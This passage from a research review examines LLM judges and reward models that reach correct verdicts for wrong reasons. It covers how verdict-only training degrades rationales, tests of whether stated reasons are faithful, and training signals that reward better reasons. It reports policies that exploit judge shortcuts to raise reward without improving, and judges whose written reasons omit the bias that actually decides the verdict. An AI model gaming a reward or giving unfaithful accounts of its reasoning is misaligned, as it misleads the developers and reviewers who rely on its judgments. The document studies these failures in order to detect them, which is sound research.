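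An example from Sun and colleagues shows what such a comparison should catch. A user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. Qwen3-8B picked A in two separate samples, so a verdict filter would keep both rationales. It found the conversion error in one, but in the other it called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A partly for using the standard rounded speed of light.

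### Matching a person's main arguments

Two of the three papers have a first author named Wang, so this section refers to them by their methods, RM-NLHF and RationaleRM. For RM-NLHF, the work on natural language feedback, Wang and colleagues ran judges on held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each rationale with the annotators' reasons. In the version of this comparison that the paper settles on, Gemini picks out the core arguments from both, meaning those strong enough to justify the verdict alone, and counts the matches. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer.

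If the human gives h core arguments, the judge gives j, and m of them match, the score is

F1 = 2m / (h + j)

The score falls when the judge misses an argument or adds one of its own. In training, Wang and colleagues counted a rationale as sound if it scored above 0.5, and they presumably used the same cutoff for the measurement.

When the verdict was right, the rationale was still flawed by this measure 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7B version of RM-R1. Nearly all rationales for wrong verdicts were flawed too. In one example from the paper, the judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct and picks A for its structure. The human also picked A, but because B wrongly blamed the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness.

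On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid working. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast with judging to guessing, which works far better when there are only two possible verdicts. That probably explains much of the difference, but the two checks also differed. Gemini compared each mathematics solution with a correct one, and could presumably accept a valid solution that used a different method. In the judging check, a valid reason got no credit if the annotator hadn't mentioned it.

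### Counting the reasons

RationaleRM, the project behind *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measures how many of the human annotators' reasons a judge also gives. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to split the annotators' comments on each of 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into a checklist of three to seven separate points. The judge lists five reasons in order of importance. A second model, from the Qwen3 family, then matches these reasons to the checklist and scores each match from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, giving vague reasons 0.

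Each reason can count only once. Otherwise "B follows the instructions better" might match three items on the checklist. If Sₖ is the highest total that any such matching gives for pair k, and nₖ is the number of human reasons, then

rationale consistency = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / nₖ

In the Tips ads example, o3 scored 3/4 and o3-mini 0/4. o3 missed the experts' objection to A's hashtags, which they thought unsuitable for ads. Over the whole test the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

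A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of right verdicts had wrong reasons, because the average includes wrong verdicts and judges lose points for missing lesser errors. A judge that finds the one decisive error but none of the three lesser points on a checklist gets 0.25, and a judge that gives five reasons can't score above 0.71 on a checklist of seven.

Wang and colleagues call the o3-mini pattern "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The name is confusing because in AI safety it usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. The experiments give no evidence that o3-mini was hiding anything.

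### Finding the deciding factor

In *R-Align*, Lai and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether the rationale identifies what decided the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro does the grading in three steps:

1. It reads a reference rationale and extracts the factors that settled the verdict, such as a factual error or a broken instruction.
2. It checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names those factors.
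3. It marks the rationale correct or incorrect.

A rationale fails if it cites a problem with tone when the reference cites a calculation error, or if it gives only a vague reason like "A is more detailed than B". Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationales fail.

The table gives results in percent for some of the judges tested, all from 2025. PPE Preference contains chat answers with human verdicts.

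| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
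| RM-R1, 32B, from Qwen | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 73.2 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than seven points across these judges, while spurious correctness varies more than tenfold. RRM-32B, an open-weight judge trained with reinforcement learning on verdicts, is about as accurate as Qwen3-14B but gives the wrong reasons much more often.

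Lai and colleagues observe that stronger models have lower rates of being right for the wrong reasons. They also observe that versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model that think at length before answering do better than versions that don't. But the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on all three tests (29.5% against 24.9% on HelpSteer3).

### Does outcome-only training make it worse?

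RRM-32B's high rate doesn't show that training caused the problem, because the table has no result for the model it started from. To test that, we need to compare the same judge before and after training. Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded only correct verdicts.

| Judge | Test | Accuracy, before → after | Spurious correctness, before → after |
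|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 |
| 8B | PPE Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 |
| 14B | PPE Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 |

The 14B judge's rationales got seven to nine points worse on every test, while its verdicts became barely more accurate. On RewardBench 2, the share of all pairs with both a right verdict and a matching rationale fell from 70.2% to 62.5%.

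The 8B judge improved by one point on HelpSteer3, which is small enough to be chance. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching rationale rose from 62.4% to 66.1%, more than half of the accuracy gain. Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding verdicts alone encourages superficial heuristics. The 14B results support this conclusion, but the 8B results mostly don't. With one run at each size, it's hard to say why the larger judge fared worse.

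The RationaleRM result is in the same direction as the 14B result. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 judge on HelpSteer3 with GRPO, rewarding only its verdicts. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 pairs, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on 207 creative-writing pairs annotated by a different group of people.

They also had DeepSeek-R1 check each reason for seven flaws:

- **Style only:** the reason concerns format, length or tone instead of content.
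- **Generic correctness:** it calls one answer more correct without citing evidence.
- **Generic relevance:** it calls one answer more relevant without pointing to anything in it.
- **One-sided praise:** it praises one answer without comparing it with the other.
- **Unfalsifiable:** nobody could check it against the answers.
- **Non sequitur:** the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.
- **Contradiction:** it conflicts with another reason in the same rationale.

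One-sided praise rose from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Unfalsifiable reasons and reasons about style alone also became more common. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. In their account, the judge gradually stops checking evidence because checking takes effort and earns little extra reward.

However, one of their examples suggests that part of the decline may be due to wording. Two answers list the moves of Valencia Inferno, a fighter in *Streets of Rage*. Answer B misnames the setting as "streets of anger", formats its lists inconsistently and leaves out a section on unique abilities. Before training, the judge noted that A included that section, and the grader gave it credit for one of the three human reasons. After outcome-only training, the judge wrote that A included all the required sections. The grader gave it no credit for this,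 although it is nearly the same point.

Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to keep only points about problems and errors when it split the human comments into checklists. A judge that switches from "B lacks the section" to "A has every section" will therefore match the checklist less often, even if both reasons describe the same difference. So the fall in rationale consistency and the rise in one-sided praise could partly reflect the same change in wording. That change wouldn't explain the growing number of reasons about style, though.

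The prompt also affects how often judges give one-sided praise. Sun and colleagues required judges to write an observation about each answer under every criterion, and the rate of one-sided praise was 3.6% even before the improvement their paper reports. Generic claims of correctness were much more common, at 35.0%.

In the RM-NLHF project, a judge trained only on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques on HelpSteer3, and favoured words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". A judge that was also rewarded for matching human reasons used 4,436. But Wang and colleagues don't give a count for the judge before training, so the reward for matching human reasons may have widened the judge's vocabulary, and the verdict reward may not have narrowed it.

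### Judges trained by filtering

All of these results come from reinforcement learning. None of the three projects fine-tuned a judge on its own filtered rationales and then graded its reasons, and the two methods could well give different results. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection over many updates, so a kind of reason that is slightly favored has much more time to become common than it would in a round or two of filtering.

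Sun and colleagues, who used fine-tuning followed by DPO, come closest to a direct measurement. They scored the reasons given by three versions of a judge on RationaleRM's 1,000 pairs, using a variant of the measure that gives more credit for putting matching reasons first. The untrained judge scored 0.206. A version trained without their special pairs, in which both rationales reach the right verdict but one is better argued, scored 0.221. The judge's reasons therefore became slightly closer to the human ones, whereas reinforcement learning had pushed them further away.

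This isn't a clean test of filtering. GPT-4o wrote three of the eight candidate rationales for each pair and Qwen3-8B wrote the other five, so the judge wasn't learning only from its own rationales. The full method also uses a rationale-quality score to help choose the fine-tuning texts. If Sun and colleagues kept that step when they removed the special pairs, the 0.221 doesn't come from selecting by verdict alone. DPO also trains on the rejected rationales.

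The two RM-R1 judges in the earlier table offer a weaker hint. The one built from Qwen was trained to copy rationales from Claude and o3 before its reinforcement learning, and the other wasn't. They are about equally accurate, but the judge that copied rationales has much lower spurious correctness. Copying may have taught it to give better reasons, or its starting model may already have given better reasons.

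Researchers could easily do a proper test of how often these judges are right for the wrong reasons. They could repeat the self-taught evaluator's five training rounds, save the judge after each one, and grade its rationales on the RationaleRM pairs. They could grade a judge trained on unfiltered rationales the same way for comparison.

### How good are the measures?

Two of the three projects tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, and their results differ considerably. Flawed rationales accompanied 26.1% of its right verdicts by RM-NLHF's measure and 12.4% by R-Align's. The prompts may have differed, but the definitions alone could produce a gap of this size. R-Align requires a judge to name the deciding factors and allows it to add others, while RM-NLHF penalizes additions. When annotators found a fatal error, the RM-NLHF grader counts only that error, so h = 1. A judge that finds it and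 gives two more core arguments scores 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5, which isn't above the cutoff. Such figures are therefore better for comparing judges than for estimating how often any one of them is right for the wrong reasons.

The RM-NLHF researchers tested graders on 49 rationales they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. Without human reasons for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 36 of the 49 (73%), and two smaller models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini agreed on only 13, well below chance. It may have approved almost everything in a sample where most rationales were flawed. When Gemini instead compared the rationales' core arguments with human ones, it agreed with the labels on 45 (92%).

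With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. If it is 92% and errors are equally likely in both directions, a measured rate of 26.1% would correspond to a true rate of about 21%, because some of the apparent flaws would be grading mistakes. RM-R1's 44.2% would hardly change.

RationaleRM's scores don't depend much on which model does the matching. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical results (R² = 0.983), and the ranking of judges was similar on the creative-writing pairs. Wang and colleagues inspected 93 of the checklists by hand and found that they reflected the original comments. These checks show that the measure is consistent, but the models could agree even if the checklists were incomplete.

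A more obvious problem with R-Align is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and graded against them. For RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, Gemini saw the label first and was told to "support the label", so these references are hinted rationales. If it found no important difference between the answers, it had to explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justified the verdict. A judge that cites a different minor factor on such a pair counts as spuriously correct, even though its reason may be no worse. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the comments of three annotators, which ties the references more closely to human judgment.

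The arrangement should also favour Gemini 3 Pro as a judge. On PPE Preference, it agreed with the human label only 62.7% of the time, but when it did, its rationale matched its own reference 98.4% of the time. The advantage can't be very large, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Gemini's references more than 90% of the time on the same dataset. Still, it is a reason to doubt the 5.6% figure on HelpSteer3.

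Lai and colleagues had people regrade the rationales for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, and Gemini's grades agreed closely with theirs (F1 of 0.90). The people judged whether each rationale was consistent with a reference that Gemini had written, so the check supports Gemini's grading but not its references.

A judge might also give a good reason that the reference leaves out. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice, because strong models would fail often if valid reasons often differed from the reference, and they don't. This argument is fairly good on HelpSteer3, where GPT-5 fails about 12% of the time. Valid alternative reasons would have to be far more common in RRM-32B's rationales than in GPT-5's to explain its 59% failure rate. The argument is less convincing on the other two tests, where the references come from a strong model alone, since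 strong models could give the same reasons because they were trained on similar text.

The objection is stronger against RationaleRM, where a judge has to reproduce a whole checklist. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o read 500 annotated pairs and list the issues that should decide each comparison. It found only 30% of the issues in the human references. GPT-4o may have missed some of the rest, and others may be issues that one careful reader would mention and another wouldn't. The natural baseline is how well one annotator's reasons match another's on the same pair, which could be measured because HelpSteer3 has at least three annotators per pair. The best judges' score of 0.4 would be nearly human if annotators scored 0.5 against each other, but poor if they scored 0.9.

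### Grading without a reference

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) doesn't use references. Its grader is given both answers, is told which one won, and decides whether the rationale gives a specific, substantive reason for the verdict. Remarks about formatting or conciseness don't count, so the bullet-list rationale from the failed presentation would fail, while any real reason could pass. However, the grader has to identify real reasons without help, and the unaided graders in the RM-NLHF test did this badly.

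In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers checked whether models had worked out their verdicts. They marked 30% to 75% of a weak model's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format of the discussion. Stronger Qwen models had derived or evaluated the answer themselves in essentially every correct verdict.

Sun and colleagues split the task into smaller checks based on their three ways a rationale can fail, and tested the resulting score by deliberately damaging 2,000 rationales. The score dropped for 89.5% of rationales with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those missing key issues. It also dropped for about a fifth of the rationales whose only change was added details that were true but irrelevant. Omissions are therefore the hardest of these flaws to detect without a reference, and the judges in the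 Tips and French Revolution examples failed mainly by omission.

Checking only that the rationale supports the verdict detects very little, though it would be easier. In the speed of light example, the rationale that called five minutes correct got full marks on this check. *PRIMEAPE* found that judges can also write supporting rationales for verdicts that disagree with human preferences.

A more practical test is whether a rationale helps someone improve an answer. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) had several models revise their answers using critiques from two trained judges. Every model improved with critiques from CompassJudger-2, while critiques from RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B often made the answers worse. This test measures something slightly different, since a critique can help with revision without naming what decided the comparison.

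None of these methods can show whether the reasons a judge writes are the ones that determined its verdict. A judge could choose an answer because it has bullet points, justify the choice by citing empathy, and still do well on every measure here. Sun and colleagues come closest to testing for this. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, and checked whether the judge's rationale changed with it. In the baseline results, 34.0% of the Llama judge's new rationales repeated a claim that the edit had made false, as did 30.5% of the Qwen judge's. A rationale that does change shows that the judge read the edited passage, but the verdict may still have come from something else.

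## Do wrong reasons matter if the verdict is right?

A policy never receives the judge's rationale. When Lai and colleagues train a policy, the judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, and the policy receives +1 if the judge prefers its answer and −1 if not. Two judges that agreed on every pair would train the policy identically, however different their rationales. A developer who only wants a reward could reasonably conclude that bad rationales don't matter.

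Some evidence suggests that a judge can be useful even when its reasons are wrong. In the RationaleRM project, Wang and colleagues trained a policy with a judge that had learned from verdicts alone, the kind of training that had moved a judge's reasons further from human ones. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, still rose from 12.6% to 19.1% on hard prompts and from 41.1% to 62.0% on creative writing. A judge that was also rewarded for its reasons produced larger gains, but the verdict-only judge achieved about three quarters of those gains on both parts.

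The objection's weak point is the phrase "every pair". Benchmarks compare judges on a few thousand fixed pairs, while a policy keeps writing new answers and moves towards whatever the judge rewards. Suppose the kinder answer is the only one with bullets in 90% of a benchmark's pairs. A judge that always picks the answer with bullets scores at least 90%. A policy trained with that judge can add bullets to every answer without becoming any kinder, and if the reference answers have no bullets, it wins every comparison. All its answers then get the same reward, so the judge can't help it learn to write kinder ones, despite scoring well on the benchmark.

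### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues tested whether this happens with real judges. They trained Qwen3-8B as the policy, using reference answers from another model. Answers that exceeded the reference's length by a set margin (40% to 60%, depending on the reference's length) automatically earned −1, so the policy couldn't win just by writing more.

One experiment compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. RRM-32B more often gave the wrong reasons for a right verdict. When each judge was used to train a policy, the reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and general chat, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

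Lai and colleagues call this a collapse but don't state the final score. Their published correlations imply that the policy trained with RRM-32B as its judge averaged about 54.8 across the tests, up from 53.9 before training, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B. So the RRM-32B policy seems to have ended up close to where it started, even as its reward kept rising. Similarly, in the experiment with two 4B judges, both agreed almost equally well with a gold-standard judge, but only the distilled one trained good policies.

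### How much can seven judges show?

Lai and colleagues then correlated the quality of the policies with the benchmark scores of seven judges. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for accuracy and 0.947 for the share of pairs where the judge gave the right verdict and a matching rationale. They conclude that matching rationales predict how well a judge will train a policy, and that accuracy mostly doesn't.

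Seven judges are very few for such a claim. A correlation of 0.366 among seven points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The researchers also trained four of the judges themselves, and rewarded two of those specifically for matching the reference rationales. The low figure for accuracy depends heavily on RRM-32B, the only judge not built from a Qwen3 model. The table shows the correlations recalculated from the published scores without RRM-32B.

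| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Matching rationale, all seven | Matching rationale, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Matching rationales still predict policy quality better on all three benchmarks, but accuracy no longer looks like a poor predictor.

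A more direct test is to compare judges before and after outcome-only training. In the next table, the second column gives the share of HelpSteer3 pairs with a correct verdict and a matching rationale, and the other columns give the policy's average scores.

| Judge that trained the policy | Right verdict, matching rationale | Mathematics, science, code, instructions | General chat | All eight tests |
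|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 39.5 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 40.4 | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 14B, untrained | 44.5 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 40.1 | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |

Training the 8B judge on verdicts made it half a point worse at training a policy, even though its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 6.5 points. Its share of matching rationales on HelpSteer3 also rose slightly, so based on the correlation, its policy should have been slightly better. The 14B judge's share fell by more than four points, yet its policy came out slightly better. With only a single run, neither difference in the overall average means much.

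The results by type of test are more worrying. The policy trained with the outcome-only 8B judge got worse on all five tests outside general chat. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, fell from 67.6% to 58.3%. It improved a great deal on the three general chat tests, but language models grade those, so some of the improvement may come from writing answers that appeal to judges.

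I would treat unsound rationales as a warning sign. They can't harm the policy directly, but a judge that gives bad reasons on familiar pairs may be relying on something that will lead to wrong verdicts on unfamiliar ones. The warning is useful only if the rationale is at least somewhat related to how the judge reaches its verdict.

### What makes a rationale faithful?

A rationale is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the verdict, whether or not those reasons are sound. In the example of the failed presentation, suppose a judge picks answer A because it uses bullet points. If the rationale cites the bullet points, it is faithful but unsound, and anyone who reads it can see the problem. If it cites empathy instead, it is sound but unfaithful, and a policy could still exploit the judge's preference for bullet points.

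*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, points out that a model that grades reasoning from the text alone can't tell genuine reasoning from a justification invented afterwards. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something and see what else changes. Such work on judges is recent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses several studies in which writing explanations brought judges' scores closer to human ones, but notes that none examined whether the explanations were faithful.

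The definitions don't all agree either. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it adds no information about the verdict once we know the relevant features of the texts. In the notation used earlier, that is roughly p(v|r,x) = p(v|x). This makes sense for a judge that decides first and explains later. But if the judge writes its rationale first, the same equation describes a rationale with no influence on the verdict, which is the failure we want to detect. The definition in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) suits such a judge better. It requires the final decision to depend causally on what the model wrote before it, so a relevant edit to that text should change the decision.

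### Changing what the judge reads

In one such test, Sun and colleagues edited an answer and checked whether the judge's rationale changed to match. In the light-travel example, an edit might correct answer B's conversion error, and the judge should then no longer criticize that error. The Llama judge updated its assessment of the edited issue in 64.5% of cases at baseline and in 88.9% after training that also took the quality of rationales into account. The Qwen judge's rate rose from 87.2% to 93.4%. The share of rationales containing outdated claims fell from roughly a third for each judge to 11.1% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. Qwen's baseline figures add up to more than 100%, so some rationales must have included both the updated assessment and the old claim.

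These are large improvements, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish that the rationales reflect the model's actual decision process. It would also be useful to record whether the verdict changed along with the rationale when an edit should have reversed the verdict.

Another approach is to add irrelevant information and check whether the judge's stated reasons mention it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. They tested six judges on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing. On the factual pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by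 71 points, and it never mentioned the labels either.

On the factual pairs, two judges' rationales mentioned the dates more often, 46% of the time for Gemma-3-27B and 57% for Qwen3-235B, though their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, their choices shifted by about 30 points, but their rationales mentioned the dates only 0% and 5% of the time. A judge's rationales may therefore reveal a shortcut on one kind of task and omit it on another.

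These results may not fully apply to the judges discussed so far. The models had to give their choice before their reason, so the reason probably couldn't have influenced the choice. The models are also fairly old, and none had been trained on filtered rationales. But the experiment does show that if a judge's reasons don't mention a shortcut, that is weak evidence that the judge isn't using it.

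Tapwal and colleagues ran a similar test on five small judges. They used pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other, and labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed a lot, with a reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those figures are hard to interpret because, by the paper's formula, two unrelated texts would score around 0.5. They may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

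The results on the order of writing are clearer. Each judge saw false labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time. Asking them to work through a list of criteria first made almost no difference. When judges had to write notes with quotations from the texts before any verdict, and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed their verdict only 5% to 22% of the time. Writing reasons first apparently isn't enough, because a judge can still ignore them and rely on the label.

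### Changing what the judge writes

The most direct way to find out whether a rationale drives the verdict is to edit the rationale. This is difficult with ordinary prose because it's rarely obvious what verdict an edited paragraph should lead to. Somov and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into a decision. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the weights of the items marked true determine the grade. They flipped some of the marks and asked the model for the grade again.

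Averaged over twelve models, the grade matched the model's own rubric 63% of the time, and it matched both before and after the edit only 46% of the time. Some of these failures were probably arithmetic errors, since most of the problem disappeared when the models could pass the rubric to a tool that calculated the result.

Arithmetic is a less likely explanation in a fact-checking task, where the model answers a few yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict. The average still fell, from about 72% to 49%. Models were right 82% of the time on this task without writing any intermediate answers, so they could often reach a verdict directly from the input and ignore the intermediate answers they were given. A judge comparing two answers is in much the same position, because it can still see both when it gives its verdict. Somov and colleagues describe the intermediate text as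 "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

A good judge might rightly ignore an edit that inserts a false claim into its rationale. But the models were generally more likely to follow edits that introduced an error than edits that corrected one. This may be partly because the corrections applied only to cases the model had got wrong, which tend to be harder. Even so, a person who fixes a mistake in a judge's rationale can't assume that the verdict will change to match.

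A simpler test is to remove the rationale. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent without it. On harder comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly. So writing a rationale helps weak judges stay consistent, but some strong ones may reach much the same verdict without it. Because a judge can be consistently wrong, the test doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct.

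Training can also weaken the link between rationale and verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for matching human reasons, it started giving verdicts that contradicted its rationales. *RFEval* (2026), which studies models that solve problems, found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, and suggests that fine-tuning is safer because it trains the model on the whole text, not just the answer. If that holds for judges, filtered fine-tuning might harm faithfulness less than reinforcement learning on verdicts. But a model can learn to imitate coherent text without learning to rely on it, so this would need testing.

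### Looking inside the judge

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studies judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, rather than the written text. On pairs where the answer that looks better is actually worse, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time on average. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. So the judges' activations often contained information about which answer was better even when the verdict was wrong.

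A rationale could be sound but unfaithful if the judge drew on information about the answers to describe them, while a bias towards length or position settled the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram found internal pathways that carry these two biases and could switch them off. They also showed that editing activations around the middle of the network can change the verdict. Their evidence supports the claims that the information is present and that changing it affects the verdict. They distinguish these from the claim that the judge actually used the information to reach its verdict, which their evidence does not support.

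Researchers could combine this method with written rationales. For example, if a judge picks answer A and its rationale cites the answer's empathy, they could switch off the pathway that responds to formatting and ask for the verdict again. If the verdict changes to B, the remarks about empathy didn't decide the original verdict.

### People who rely on rationales

The rationale doesn't affect the policy, but people who check a judge often read little else, because comparing two long answers takes time and reading the rationale is a quicker way to see whether the verdict makes sense. In the Tips example, a hurried reader could easily accept o3-mini's praise for the heading about the character limit without counting anything.

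Model-written arguments can change people's minds even on everyday questions. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to 200 commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people saw a rationale for or against an answer. The effect could well be stronger on technical subjects, where readers have less knowledge to check the argument against.

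*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who see a model's assessment before making their own tend to agree with it, even when it is demonstrably wrong. This can contaminate the labels. If annotators approve a judge's verdicts after reading its persuasive rationales, and developers use those verdicts as labels, the next judge will learn from the mistakes the annotators approved.

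A rationale can also mislead by omission. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed critique from a model influenced which issues human supervisors paid attention to. Someone who verifies every claim in a rationale may still miss a serious error it doesn't mention.

People may still be better off with rationales. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) points out that a model's fact-checking notes may contain search results and quotations that help a person even when the model's conclusion is wrong. But *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied people checking a model that is usually but not always right, found that it was not easy to help them meaningfully.

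As a precaution, developers can have people record their own verdict and main reason before seeing the judge's. They can also mix in some rationales with known errors, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends for model outputs, and reward the people who catch them. Some of these rationales should argue well for the right verdict but omit the point that decides it, because a reader who checks only the verdict would accept them.

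## Which training signals reward better reasons?

In the example of the failed presentation, a verdict filter treats the rationale about empathy and the one about bullets alike. To favour the one about empathy, training needs a signal that distinguishes the two. Four methods from 2026 provide such a signal. RationaleRM, R-Align and RM-NLHF compare the judge's reasons with those written by people or a stronger model, while DeCert checks the judge's reasons against the answers.

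### Multiplying the verdict reward

For RationaleRM, Wang and colleagues turned the comments of HelpSteer3's annotators into checklists of reasons. They then trained judges with GRPO on the product of two scores:

R = AP × 1(v = v*)

The second factor is the usual reward for a correct verdict. The first is average precision, which depends on how many of the human reasons the judge gives and how early it gives them:

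AP = (1/n) Σₖ P@k · hit(k)

Here n is the number of human reasons, hit(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge gives three. If the judge's first and third reasons match, AP is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its first and second match instead, AP is 0.5.

Rewarding AP alone failed. The judge got no reward for a correct verdict, and its verdicts stopped following from its rationales. When the reward is AP multiplied by verdict correctness, good reasons get no reward unless the verdict is also correct.

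The table compares this reward with a verdict-only reward in otherwise identical training.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| 30B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 30B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

JudgeBench is small, so the 30B judge's gain of 6.3 points comes from 22 pairs. Most of those pairs test knowledge or coding, and accuracy on coding pairs rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that verdict-only training doesn't teach a reliable notion of correct code. That seems plausible, because guessing which program is broken is far easier than guessing where the bug is.

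The judge's reasons also became more like human ones. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 0.251 before training to 0.372, whereas verdict-only training had lowered it. On the creative-writing pairs, which other people had annotated, it rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. So on unfamiliar material, the method mostly prevented the decline that verdict-only training causes. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, but the checklists contain only faults, so training a judge to match them gives it little incentive to praise anything.

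A policy trained with the 30B judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain requirements, such as word limits, which a policy can ignore more easily when its judge has learned only from verdicts.

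The reward has a loophole, since adding reasons to the end of the list never lowers AP. If a judge with a score of 0.5 adds ten more reasons, its score rises to 0.56 if only the last one matches and stays at 0.5 if none do. The researchers limited judges to a fixed number of reasons in testing but not in training, so the test results don't come from longer lists, but the judge may still have learned to write longer lists.

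### Requiring the deciding factor

R-Align uses a stricter rule. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and a grader finds that the rationale names the deciding factors from a reference rationale, and 0 otherwise.

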